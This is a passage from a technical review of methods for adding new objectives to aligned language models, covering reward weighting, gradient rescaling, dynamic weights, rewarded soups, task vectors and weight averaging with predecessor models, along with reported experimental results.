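The third reward reduced errors on all four sets, but over-long answers became more common on three of them. With separate normalisation, over-long answers were less of a problem, but the share of tests passed fell on all four sets, by up to 3.3 points. Some of the smaller differences may be noise.

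Varying the weights by prompt can limit this dilution. *Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network on the reward scores of responses that people preferred, so that it can predict suitable weights for each prompt. A criterion for emotional reliance could then count heavily in a conversation about attachment and very little in a request for code.

### How many runs it takes

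Mapping every trade-off takes one run for each weighting. If the weights of $N$ objectives move in steps of 0.1 and sum to one, the number of weightings is

$$\binom{N+9}{N-1}$$

which gives 11 for two objectives, 66 for three and 286 for four. Gupta and colleagues describe this growth as exponential. For a fixed step it is only polynomial, but five objectives already require 1,001 runs.

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, timed the eleven runs for helpfulness and harmlessness on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The runs took 101.94 hours on an A100 graphics processor, or about 9.3 hours each. At the same time per run, three objectives would take about 610 hours and four about 2,650.

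A developer who ships one model needs only one acceptable weighting of the objectives. The previous release's weighting is a natural place to start, so a few training runs may be enough.

Changing a reward's weight sometimes barely changes the model. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics problems with two rewards, one for correct answers and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length limit was much easier to learn than correctness, and the model learned it first, partly by sacrificing accuracy. With GRPO and equal weights, accuracy on the AIME competition problems fell from 55.4% to 50.2%. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only at 0.25.

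Making the easy reward conditional on the hard one worked better. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, AIME accuracy under separate normalisation rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of over-long answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. A developer could protect an old objective in the same way. If a response had to score at least 0.8 on the first reward to earn anything for the new one, answer B would drop to 0.48 and A would again score higher.

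### Gradients that pull against each other

The gradient of a scalarised reward is the weighted sum of the separate objectives' gradients. A small step changes each objective by an amount roughly proportional to the inner product of the step and that objective's gradient. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients of its two objectives are $g_1 = (10, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$. A small step along their average, $(4.5, 0.5)$, raises the first objective but lowers the second, because the inner product of the average and $g_2$ is $4.5 \times (-1) + 0.5 \times 1 = -4$.

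The damage comes from the gradients' unequal lengths, although the gradients also conflict. If the developer divides each gradient by its length before averaging, the result is about $(0.15, 0.35)$, which raises both objectives. Rescaling the rewards helps for the same reason, but gradients can differ in length even when the rewards have the same range.

Gradient-adaptive policy optimisation (GAPO), which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, propose, builds this rescaling into each training step. Let $J_i$ be the average reward on objective $i$. GAPO looks for the mixture of rescaled gradients with the smallest length:

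$$\min_{\alpha}\; \Big\| \sum_i \alpha_i\, \frac{\nabla J_i}{\|\nabla J_i\|^{p}} \Big\|^2, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

The power $p$ is 1 or 2. A small step along the smallest mixture improves every objective unless that mixture is zero, in which case no small step can improve them all. Without the rescaling, this is the older multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which raises all objectives at the same rate and so slows progress on any that still need a lot of improvement. With $p = 1$, objectives with longer gradients improve faster, and the solution for two objectives is the average of their unit-length gradients.

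A second version, P-GAPO, replaces the $\alpha_i$ with weights that the developer chooses. This removes the guarantee that every objective improves. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 in the example above, the second objective falls again.

Li and colleagues trained a Mistral 7B model for helpfulness and harmlessness. GAPO with $p = 1$ reached reward scores of 7.48 for helpfulness and 7.92 for harmlessness, compared with 7.34 and 5.94 for MGDA. Training on helpfulness alone gave 9.52 and −11.77. P-GAPO mostly did better than joint training on a fixed weighted sum when the weights were fairly even (0.4 and 0.6), but slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8. Rescaling therefore helps most when a developer wants to balance the two objectives. These results come from one model, and the researchers computed gradients only for its last layer to save memory.

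In Bhandari and colleagues' experiments, the gradients of old and new objectives were almost at right angles. If that holds in a joint run, small steps will improve both objectives with any positive weights, and differences in their scale may matter more than conflict between them. Developers who have only preference pairs can also manage gradients directly, as *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) does for several preference losses at once. The paper reports better trade-offs than earlier reward-free methods.

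### Changing the weights during training

Objectives also take different amounts of time to learn. If each objective's weight is fixed, training may keep optimizing an objective that has stopped improving. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to adjust the training signal during training.

Their simpler method keeps the developer's weights but multiplies the combined reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor is larger when the latest checkpoint has extended the Pareto front on validation problems. The other method changes the weights themselves after every batch:

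$$w_i \;\leftarrow\; \frac{w_i\, e^{\eta I_i/\mu}}{\sum_k w_k\, e^{\eta I_k/\mu}}, \qquad I_i = \Big\langle \nabla J_i,\; \sum_k \nabla J_k \Big\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ sets the step size and $\mu$ damps the changes. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large, which suggests that the model still has much to learn about it. It also gains weight if its gradient points the same way as the others, so that progress on that objective helps the others.

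The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems accurately, briefly and with clear steps. The table compares equal fixed weights with the gradient-based method under three reinforcement learning algorithms. Each number is an average over the checkpoints on the Pareto front.

| Algorithm | Accuracy, fixed → dynamic | Tokens per answer | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.0% → 83.6% | 861 → 650 | 0.960 → 0.980 |
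| REINFORCE | 76.0% → 80.2% | 1,336 → 1,202 | 0.850 → 0.868 |
| RLOO | 82.0% → 82.0% | 847 → 701 | 0.937 → 0.980 |

Dynamic weighting also reached its Pareto front about six steps earlier on average, out of roughly 70. During training, the weight on brevity fell quickly to about 0.2, and most of the weight taken from brevity went to accuracy.

The comparison may overstate the method's advantage. In the simpler method's experiments, which used a constant learning rate, a GRPO run with fixed weights favouring brevity and clarity averaged 83.7% accuracy, 650 tokens and a clarity of 0.970, almost the same as dynamic weighting. The simpler method improved all three measures in some settings but slightly lowered accuracy in others, and it did not consistently save steps.

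Lu and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds against fixed weights, which cannot reach a part of the Pareto front that curves inwards. If three models score $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.4, 0.4)$, none dominates another, but the third never has the highest weighted sum. The argument is weaker for a model that samples its responses, because it could behave like the first model half the time and like the second the other half. Its average score would then be $(0.5, 0.5)$, which is higher than the third model's on both objectives.

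Dynamic weighting cannot remove a real conflict between objectives. For Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shorter answers consistently meant lower accuracy, and dynamic weighting brought only limited gains. A developer also needs to monitor which objective loses weight, because the gradient-based rule is designed to raise the unweighted sum of all objectives and could reduce the weight on an old safety reward. Adaptive weights can favour safety if the rule is designed to do so. *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization* (2026) reports that even a heavy fixed weight on alignment did not reliably suppress harmful behaviour, while adaptive weighting reduced it substantially. A developer can also set minimum scores for the old objectives instead of trading them off against the new one, as *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) does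 in training on preference pairs.

### One model for many weightings

A conditioned model takes the weights as part of its prompt, so a single training run can cover many trade-offs. Gupta and colleagues call their version multi-objective online DPO (MO-ODPO). For each training prompt, the algorithm draws a random set of weights, say 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and writes them in front of the prompt. The model produces two responses, and the reward models, which are not given the weights, score both. The algorithm treats the response with the higher weighted sum of scores as the preferred one and updates the model with a DPO step on the pair. After training, the operator can adjust the trade-off by changing the weights in the prompt.

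On dialogue and summarisation tasks, MO-ODPO's Pareto front dominated those of most methods it was compared with, and an AI judge also preferred its responses. The results depended on how the algorithm drew the weights. When it drew mostly extreme weights for dialogue, the model learned to be either helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. When it drew mostly balanced weights for summarisation, the model gave nearly the same kind of response whatever weights it was given.

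Lee and colleagues adjust the sampling of weightings during training to favour those that currently earn the lowest combined reward. Their method, MAESTRO, matched or beat the eleven separately trained models for helpfulness and harmlessness after 8.95 hours of training, compared with 101.94 hours for all eleven. This saves a lot of time for a developer who wants to offer many trade-offs, but almost none for one who wants a single trade-off, since one ordinary run took about 9.3 hours.

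Conditioning also partly remedies dilution. If an old objective scores too low after a joint run, the operator can raise its weight in the prompt without retraining.

Adding a new objective is harder. Lee and colleagues trained a model on one pair of objectives and tested it on another, changing only the text in front of the prompt. Its responses covered four to five times the range that the untrained base model covered with the same instructions. But the two pairs, harmlessness with helpfulness and humour with helpfulness, shared an objective, and a language model already learns roughly what harmlessness and humour are in pre-training. A model can infer much less from the name of a new criterion that depends on a detailed guide, like the ones OpenAI wrote with clinicians for conversations about emotional reliance. Because the model has never been rewarded for following that guide, the developer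 usually has to train again, including the old reward models and prompts to preserve the earlier objectives.

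## Training one model per reward and combining the weights

A rewarded soup avoids retraining on the old objectives because adding a reward requires training only one new specialist. Rame and colleagues proposed the method in 2023, mainly as a substitute that uses less compute than the many joint runs needed to map a Pareto front. They suggest in two sentences of an appendix that it also suits developers who keep adding objectives.

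### The recipe

The developer starts each specialist's reinforcement learning run from $\theta_0$ with the same algorithm and settings, and changes only the reward. The runs are independent, so they can happen at different times or in different organisations. To try a set of coefficients $\lambda_i$, the developer only has to average the specialists' weights using those coefficients and test the result. Running the chosen average takes no more compute than running a single specialist.

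A developer who already knows the desired reward weights $w_i$ may be able to skip most of the search for the coefficients $\lambda_i$. In an image captioning experiment, Rame and colleagues found that setting $\lambda_i = w_i$ came close to the best result.

### What averaging assumes

The recipe rests on two working hypotheses. Linear mode connectivity says that an average of the specialists scores at least as well on every objective $k$ as the average of their scores:

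$$S_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i\Big) \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i\, S_k(\theta_i)$$

Suppose the old specialist scores 0.9 on harmlessness and the new one scores 0.5. If linear mode connectivity holds, an equal mixture of their weights scores at least 0.7. This rules out a collapse, but forgetting is still possible because the mixture can score up to 0.2 lower than the old specialist.

Pareto optimality is the much stronger hypothesis that the averages cover the whole Pareto front, so that each best trade-off has a matching choice of $\lambda_i$. Rame and colleagues test this by comparing the averages with models from joint training that uses the same algorithm and settings.

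A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, is enough to separate the hypotheses. Let the losses on two objectives (lower is better) be

$$L_1 = a^2 + 4b^2, \qquad L_2 = 4(a-1)^2 + (b-1)^2$$

| Model | Weights $(a,b)$ | $L_1$ | $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist for objective 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 5 |
| Specialist for objective 2 | (1, 1) | 5 | 0 |
| Equal average of the two | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
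| Joint training with equal weights | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Linear mode connectivity holds, because the average has a loss of 1.25 on each objective, below the interpolated loss of 2.5. Pareto optimality fails, because the jointly trained model is better on both. Changing the coefficients doesn't help, because every average has $a = b$, and bringing $L_1$ down to 0.8 requires $a = b = 0.4$, where $L_2$ is 1.8. The first objective is sensitive mostly to $b$ and the second mostly to $a$, so the best compromise takes $b$ mainly from the first specialist and $a$ mainly from the second, but a soup has to use the same coefficient for both weights.

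Rame and colleagues bound the shortfall for quadratic rewards of this kind, where each parameter contributes separately. Let $M$ be the largest ratio between the two objectives' curvatures on any parameter. If each specialist is worse than the other by $\Delta$ on the other's objective, and the developer values both objectives equally, their bound simplifies to

$$\text{shortfall} \;\le\; \frac{\Delta}{4}\left(\frac{M-1}{M+1}\right)^2$$

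In the example $M$ is 4 and $\Delta$ is 5, so the limit is 0.45, which equals the gap between 1.25 and 0.8. If the two objectives have the same curvature everywhere, $M$ is 1 and averaging is optimal. As the objectives become sensitive to different parameters, the limit rises towards a quarter of $\Delta$. Giving every parameter its own coefficient would remove this shortfall, but estimating billions of coefficients is difficult. The quadratic approximation is only reasonable while the specialists stay close together.

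### Why the specialists need the same starting point

Averaging the weights of two networks that compute the same function can produce a network that computes a different one. For example, a network might have one input $x$ and two hidden units that pass on positive signals and turn negative ones into zero. With input weights $(1,-1)$ and output weights $(1,-1)$, it returns $x$. It also returns $x$ with input weights $(-1,1)$ and output weights $(-1,1)$, because this only swaps the two units. Averaging the two networks makes every weight zero, so the result returns 0 for every input.

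Networks that start from different random weights can end up in this position. Specialists that start from one pre-trained checkpoint mostly avoid it, because their units already have roles and fine-tuning moves the weights only a little. For nearby models, averaging the weights is almost the same as averaging the outputs. If $f(x,\theta)$ is the network's output, then

$$f(x,\; \lambda_1\theta_1 + \lambda_2\theta_2) = \lambda_1 f(x,\theta_1) + \lambda_2 f(x,\theta_2) + O\big(\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|^2\big)$$

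so halving the distance between the specialists cuts the error to about a quarter. In the captioning experiment, averaging the outputs themselves worked better than averaging the weights, but it meant running both models for every caption. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) also gives distance as the reason a shared checkpoint matters. It adds that some reported failures of linear connectivity may come from statistical artefacts that can be corrected after merging.

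Longer training could push the specialists too far apart to combine. Rame and colleagues doubled the number of training steps for news summaries and captions, and the soups still worked. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) measures the loss barrier between pairs of LoRA specialists, which is the highest loss on the straight line between their weights minus the average of their two losses. The barrier grew with training but stayed below 0.35, even for specialists trained until they badly overfitted. The paper attributes this to the adapters' low rank, so the result may not carry over to training all the weights.

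Because specialists must share a starting model to be averaged, a developer who moves to a newly pre-trained model has to train every specialist again. Soups therefore suit several updates to one base model better than a series of releases that each change the pre-training, as GPT-6 Astra did.

### How soups compare with joint training

Rame and colleagues used LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, for their language experiments, after training it to follow instructions. For summaries, one reward model scored completeness and another scored factual accuracy. They trained a LoRA specialist on each reward with PPO, then compared averages of the specialists' weights with models trained on both rewards jointly at several weightings. The averaged models scored above the straight line between the specialists' scores, as linear mode connectivity requires.

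The paper compares whole fronts by hypervolume, defined here as the area between a front and an ideal point, so lower is better. On news articles, the soup scored 0.367 and joint training 0.340, making joint training about 8% better. On Reddit posts, the soup scored 1.176 and joint training 1.186, making the soup about 1% better. The paper doesn't report how much these scores would vary if training were repeated. The soup came close to joint training with only two training runs, but these were easy tests, since each summary was a single sentence of 16 to 32 tokens.

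The experiment with a chat assistant provides limited evidence about conflicting criteria. Although the prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, all four reward models judged general answer quality and differed mainly in how their developers had built them. Rame and colleagues found that soups do best when the rewards are similar. When they trained an image generator on two measures of beauty, the soup's front was better than joint training's. Adding a small share of the second specialist's weights to the first's even raised the score on the first's own reward.

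Joint training scored higher than the soup once they added a third reward, which scored images for being safe to view. The safety reward tended to favour lower-quality images, so it conflicted with the other two, as a new safety criterion might in a language model. They suggest first training on all the rewards jointly, then making the specialists from that improved checkpoint, but this would require another joint run each time a reward was added. In captioning, adding a jointly trained model to the mixture improved the soup's front, so the original averages had not covered the true front.

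Two later papers looked for conditions under which specialists merge well. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) reports that specialists trained with reinforcement learning (RL) interfere less when merged than those trained with supervised fine-tuning. Rame and colleagues had seen the same thing when models were trained to locate objects in pictures. The result also fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that RL stays closer to the starting model. Specialists trained with DPO fall between the two kinds, which may help explain why a soup of DPO models did poorly in Lin and colleagues' tests.

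Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VC-Soup*, blame the preference pairs instead. They score both responses in each pair with a reward model for every objective and put the scores on a common scale. If $g_j$ is the preferred response's lead on objective $j$, the pair's consistency is

$$\mathrm{VC} = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j^2}}$$

A pair scores 0.95 if the preferred response leads by 1 on helpfulness and 0.5 on harmlessness, and 0.32 if it leads by 1 on helpfulness but trails by 0.5 on harmlessness. With two objectives, a threshold of 0.71 keeps only the pairs in which the preferred response is at least as good on both. VC-Soup trains each specialist on the pairs that pass and then averages their weights as usual. In HH-RLHF, the objectives conflicted on a large share of the pairs. Human labels don't reveal such conflicts when people judge a pair on only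 one criterion.

Xu and colleagues report that VC-Soup consistently beats existing methods, but its data filter suits a fixed list of objectives better than a growing one. An existing specialist's data was filtered without the new reward, so the developer would have to filter that data again and retrain the specialist to restore consistency. A strict filter also removes pairs in which a refusal is safer but less helpful than the alternative, and a harmlessness specialist may need those pairs.

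### Adding another reward

To add a reward to a soup, the developer trains one new specialist from $\theta_0$ and chooses all the coefficients again. Since they sum to one, the soup is also

$$\theta_{\mathrm{soup}} = \theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i, \qquad \tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$$

The difference $\tau_i$, called a task vector, contains all the weight changes from training on reward $i$. When models are combined in equal shares, adding a fifth model to four reduces each existing model's share from 25% to 20%.

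How much behaviour the soup loses depends on how the specialists interact. Suppose the score on an old objective is quadratic in the weights and peaks at the old specialist, and the other task vectors don't affect it. If the old specialist has a share of $\lambda$, the soup keeps $1-(1-\lambda)^2$ of that specialist's gain over $\theta_0$, which is 75% for a share of one half, 44% for a quarter and 36% for a fifth. Giving a new specialist a share of only 10% protects the old objectives, but the soup then gets only 19% of the new specialist's gain. The soup keeps more than these figures if the other task vectors also raise the score, and less if they lower it.

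The old specialists don't change. If the new reward does too much damage, the developer can lower its coefficient without any training, and a coefficient of zero restores the old soup exactly. This also helps when a rule no longer applies, provided one specialist learned only that rule. After sequential refinement, a developer who kept the earlier checkpoint can also return to it, but must average the two checkpoints to get a model between them.

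Adding a task vector leaves the old shares alone. The new model is

$$\theta_{\mathrm{new}} = \theta_{\mathrm{old}} + \eta\, \tau_{\mathrm{new}}$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the addition. The coefficients no longer sum to one, so the new objective doesn't have to take its share from the others. If the task vectors don't interact, the old gains survive in full.

The drawback is that each addition can move the model further from $\theta_0$, where the argument for combining weights is weaker. Even vectors with a positive cosine can cause problems. If two vectors have the same length and a cosine of 0.4, adding the second at full strength moves the model another 40% of that length along the first, past the point where the first specialist's training stopped.

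Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, use a variant with two DPO runs per objective. One run trains on the original preference pairs and the other on the same pairs with the labels swapped, which produces, for example, a helpful model $\theta_+$ and an unhelpful one $\theta_-$. The preference vector is $\theta_+ - \theta_-$. The two runs change the weights in only partly opposed directions (their cosines lie between −0.47 and −0.71), so subtracting the unhelpful model does more than lengthen the helpful model's change. On Llama 3.1 8B, full preference vectors gave a harmlessness score of 3.25, compared with 1.27 using only the changes from the runs with original labels. But a full vector is also longer than the change from the original-label run alone, so part of the improvement may come from taking a bigger step. A comparison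 at equal length would test this.

### The claim that soups prevent forgetting

In the appendix on iterative alignment, Rame and colleagues write that soups can "continually include adjusted opinions while preventing forgetting of the old behaviours". They cite two 2022 studies of weight averaging in support, one on continual learning with strong zero-shot models and the other on speech recognition. Neither concerns language models trained on rewards. Their next sentence makes the weaker claim that weight averaging "can reduce" catastrophic forgetting. The paper has no experiment that adds objectives over time.

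The claim is true of the stored specialists, because later training doesn't change them. Neither working hypothesis implies it for the combined model that people use. Even if linear mode connectivity holds, the old score can fall in proportion to the new specialist's share of the average. Pareto optimality would make the soup as good as joint training, but joint training also lowers the score on an old objective when the rewards conflict or the old one is given less weight.

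The paper's closest evidence comes from captioning. Rame and colleagues used five automatic measures of how well a caption matches captions written by people. They started with one specialist and averaged in the other four one at a time, and each addition widened the range of measures on which the soup did well. However, they had trained all the specialists in advance, and the measures overlap a good deal because most of them count shared words or phrases.

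Of the five measures, only CIDEr resembles an old objective, because the starting network had already been trained on it. A second round of CIDEr training didn't help, so Rame and colleagues used the starting network as the CIDEr specialist. The average of all five specialists beat the starting network on every measure except CIDEr. The researchers don't say how large any loss on CIDEr was.

In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) did add preferences later. They trained Tulu-7B, an open instruction-following model, on six preferences in three opposing pairs: simple or expert, concise or detailed, and friendly or unfriendly. A user picks one preference from each pair, and the system averages the weights of the three matching models. They compared this averaged model with a single model that was trained jointly on all eight combinations and receives the user's choices in the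 prompt. Excluding ties, the averaged model won 53.0% of comparisons when GPT-4 was the judge, but only 43.8% when humans were.

They then added sassy and sarcastic styles, which made 16 combinations. The soup needed two new specialists, while the joint model had to be retrained on everything. GPT-4 now preferred the soup in 59.1% of decided comparisons. This is good evidence that adding specialists can compete with retraining and take less work. The exact figure is doubtful, though, because GPT-4 and people disagreed earlier. The joint model may also have done worse because it had twice as many combinations to learn.

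The test provides little evidence about forgetting, because a new style replaced an old one instead of joining it. Every soup still combined three specialists, and the eight original combinations used the same weights as before, so they couldn't get worse. A developer who adds a criterion for emotional reliance wants it alongside helpfulness and harmlessness in the same model. That would reduce the existing specialists' shares, which this experiment never did.

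Liang and colleagues come closer to that case. On Llama 3.2 3B, they started with preference vectors for helpfulness and harmlessness, then added one for psychological support, one for honesty, or both. They trained each vector separately from the same checkpoint and added it at full strength. Because the order of addition doesn't change the sum, adding the objectives one after another would give the same results. The scores come from reward models, and higher is better.

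| Preference vectors in the model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Psychological support | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | −2.27 | −4.57 | −1.58 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.39 | 3.59 | −1.92 | −1.17 |
| The same, plus psychological support | 1.04 | 2.91 | 6.49 | −1.86 |
| The same, plus honesty | 2.27 | 3.37 | −2.60 | 0.35 |
| All four | 1.01 | 2.67 | 6.10 | −0.07 |

With all four vectors, the model kept 84% of its original gain in harmlessness and 67% of its gain in helpfulness. This is partial forgetting, even though the old vectors kept their full strength. The effect depended on which vector was added. Adding only the honesty vector raised helpfulness well above its earlier level, while adding the psychological support vector lowered both old scores and more than cancelled the small improvement in honesty from the first two vectors. With all four vectors, the model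 still scored higher than the starting model on every objective. The experiment used one small model, and most of Liang and colleagues' results come from single runs.

They also compared preference vectors with a rewarded soup for helpfulness and harmlessness. When people ranked answers from four methods, the vectors had a higher win rate on helpfulness (77.5% to 38.4%) and the soup had a higher one on harmlessness (58.6% to 52.2%). But the soup combined models trained with PPO, while the vectors came from models trained with DPO, and the training method had a large effect. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average refusal score on harmless questions was 0.10 for vectors from DPO models and 0.70 for vectors from PPO models, with the soup at 0.19. The comparison therefore can't show whether adding vectors works better than averaging weights.

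To study the losses, Liang and colleagues measured how much the strongest directions of the vectors interfere. The total was 0.41 for two vectors, 1.08 or 1.16 for three, and 2.33 for four. They describe this as growing interference, but the number of pairs also grows, from one to three to six, and the average per pair stays between 0.36 and 0.41. Each new vector therefore seems to interfere with each existing one about as much as the previous one did. If that continued, ten objectives would produce 45 interfering pairs.

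## Averaging a newly trained model with its predecessor

In a soup, every specialist starts again from $\theta_0$, so none of them can build on what the aligned model already does. A developer can instead keep training the aligned model on the new objective, as in sequential refinement, and then move its weights part of the way back:

$$\theta = \theta_{\mathrm{old}} + \omega\,(\theta_{\mathrm{new}} - \theta_{\mathrm{old}}), \qquad 0 \le \omega \le 1$$

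The averaged model is the old model at $\omega = 0$ and the new one at $\omega = 1$. The developer needs only the two checkpoints and can test many values of $\omega$ without further training. The idea comes from work on image classifiers, where it is called WiSE-FT.

### What the coefficient controls

A soup averages models that left $\theta_0$ in different directions. Here both ingredients lie on one training path, because $\theta_{\mathrm{new}}$ is where training arrived after passing through $\theta_{\mathrm{old}}$. Let $\tau_{\mathrm{old}}$ be the weight change from the first round, $\delta$ the further change from the second, and $\tau_2$ the change that training on the new reward would have produced from $\theta_0$. Then

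$$\begin{aligned}
\text{soup:} \quad & \theta_0 + \lambda_1 \tau_{\mathrm{old}} + \lambda_2 \tau_2, \quad \lambda_1 + \lambda_2 = 1\\
\text{partial return:} \quad & \theta_0 + \tau_{\mathrm{old}} + \omega\,\delta
\end{aligned}$$

Averaging the new model with its predecessor keeps the first round's weight change at full strength and shrinks only the second round's. Adding a task vector also does this, but $\tau_2$ comes from training a model that had never learned the old objective, while $\delta$ comes from training one that had. Any harm from the second round is part of $\delta$, so $\omega$ reduces it along with the benefit.

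Averaging can shrink the loss on the old score faster than the gain on the new one. If both scores are quadratic along the line between the two models, with the old score peaking at $\theta_{\mathrm{old}}$ and the new score at $\theta_{\mathrm{new}}$, an average with weight $\omega$ on the new model keeps $1-(1-\omega)^2$ of the new gain and suffers $\omega^2$ of the old loss.

| $\omega$ | New gain kept | Old loss remaining |
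|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 36% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 64% |

The advantage of averaging depends on the old score being at its peak. If the first round of training stopped early and the new reward conflicts with the old one, the old score starts to fall in proportion to $\omega$, and much of the advantage disappears.

Stopping the second round of training early also gives a model between the old and new ones. Averaging gives different weights, because training follows a curved path and the average lies on the straight line between its endpoints. Only experiments can show whether the averaged weights are better.

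### Recovering general abilities after RLHF

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one behind OrthAlign, tested this on a related problem, the loss of pre-trained abilities during RLHF (the "alignment tax"). They trained OpenLLaMA-3B to follow instructions, then ran ten rounds of rejection sampling on HH-RLHF, with 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts per round. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept getting worse, while common-sense question answering improved before it declined.

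Across the range of $\omega$, averaging the weights from before and after RLHF gave a better trade-off between reward and retained ability than nearly all the alternatives, which included early stopping, penalties on weight changes, LoRA and distillation from the old model. In a separate test with PPO, averaging also beat three strengths of KL penalty.

Replaying pre-training text did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. The largest replay sample was four times the size of the alignment data (400 million tokens) but only about 0.1% of the pre-training text (1.2 trillion tokens). A developer who wants to protect an earlier reward has far fewer preference pairs to replay and could use a large share of them, so replay may well do better in that case.

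The effect of averaging varied between layers. When Lin and colleagues averaged only the first 8 of the model's 26 layers and kept the rest from the RLHF model, both the reward and the general abilities improved. They explain this with a simplified classifier in which each model relies on $n$ features, $n_o$ of them shared, and each feature fails with probability $p$. For two similar tasks, averaging changes the strength of the evidence from

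$$(1-p)\sqrt{n} \quad \text{to} \quad (1-p)\,\frac{\sqrt{2}\,n}{\sqrt{n+n_o}}$$

and accuracy rises with this quantity. If the models share no features, the evidence is 41% stronger, because different features seldom fail together. If they share all of them, nothing changes, and averaging brings no gain for unrelated tasks either. Early layers handle things like word meaning that most tasks need, which would explain why averaging them helps.

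Heterogeneous model averaging (HMA) exploits this by giving the early, middle and late layers separate coefficients. It fixes the coefficients' mean and chooses the three values that make high-reward responses from the RLHF model most probable. This requires no data on the abilities to be preserved. Dividing the model into six or nine parts raised the reward further but lowered reading comprehension.

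Lin and colleagues recommend a coefficient of 0.2 for both kinds of averaging and say it reduces the alignment tax without hurting alignment. The table shows results for HMA at that setting on two chat models that other developers had trained with DPO. The win rates are against GPT-4's answers, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Win rate | Reading comprehension | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
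| Zephyr-7B-β, before → after averaging | 8.10% → 9.32% | 37.47 → 38.93 | 66.34 → 66.55 | 36.55 → 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma, before → after averaging | 11.3% → 11.5% | 41.15 → 42.45 | 66.3 → 66.4 | 38.09 → 38.71 |

In the paper's formula, a coefficient of 0.2 means four-fifths of each weight comes from the model before preference training. Surprisingly, this averaged model wins more often than the fully trained one. Perhaps DPO overshot, and a smaller step in the same direction was better. A developer should test several values before relying on 0.2.

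The predecessor in all these experiments had no preference training, so the new training could not undo gains on an earlier reward. Giving the predecessor more weight in the average recovers general ability but reduces alignment.

### Returning after every round

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, made the partial return one step of a repeated procedure. The first author had also led the rewarded soups paper, but WARP (weight averaged rewarded policies) uses a single reward. Each iteration has four steps:

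1. Start several reinforcement learning runs from the same weights $\theta_{\mathrm{init}}$, with the same reward model but the prompts in a different order.
2. During each run, apply the KL penalty against a moving average of that run's own weights, $\theta_{\mathrm{ema}} \leftarrow 0.99\,\theta_{\mathrm{ema}} + 0.01\,\theta$, in place of a fixed reference model.
3. Merge the finished runs by spherical interpolation.
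4. Set $\theta_{\mathrm{init}} \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,\theta_{\mathrm{init}} + \eta\,\theta_{\mathrm{merged}}$, usually with $\eta = 0.3$, and begin the next iteration there.

Only the fourth step is a partial return, with $\eta$ in the role of $\omega$. The third merges parallel runs, as a soup does, though all of them pursue one reward. For two runs that changed the weights by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, with an angle $\Omega$ between the changes, an equal spherical merge is

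$$\theta_{\mathrm{merged}} = \theta_{\mathrm{init}} + \frac{\sin(\Omega/2)}{\sin \Omega}\,(\delta_1 + \delta_2)$$

The angles were close to 90°, so the factor was about 0.71. If the two changes are equally long, the spherically merged change has the same length, whereas an ordinary average would be 29% shorter. Ramé and colleagues found that the spherical merge earned more reward but had a slightly higher KL divergence from the original model.

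The starting weights make up 37% of the second step's moving-average reference after 100 training steps and less than 1% after 500, so the penalty gradually stops keeping the new model close to the original. This makes the fourth step, which moves the weights back toward the original model, more important. At a given divergence from the original model, the interpolated models had higher rewards than the checkpoints along the training runs.

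The researchers ran five iterations on Google's Gemma 7B, with two runs in each. Raters compared the results with other open models on a scale where a slight preference counts as 0.5, a clear one as 1 and a strong one as 1.5. Against Mixtral 8x7B, a single run with the moving reference averaged 0.07, and the five WARP iterations averaged 0.13, 0.16, 0.18, 0.16 and 0.17. The score stopped rising after the third iteration. By then WARP had used 46,000 training steps, compared with 9,000 for a standard run, so some of the improvement may come from additional training.

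The third-iteration model also beat Google's Gemma 7B 1.1 on all six general benchmarks. It scored 66.8 against 55.6 on school mathematics (GSM8K), and 57.6 against 56.4 on the broad knowledge test MMLU. But Gemma 1.1 is a separately trained release, so the comparison can't measure how much ability the model would have lost without being averaged with its predecessor. Ramé and colleagues mainly measure forgetting by KL divergence from the starting model, which Chen and colleagues found to be an unreliable indicator of what a model forgets.

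### Merged reference models in iterative DPO

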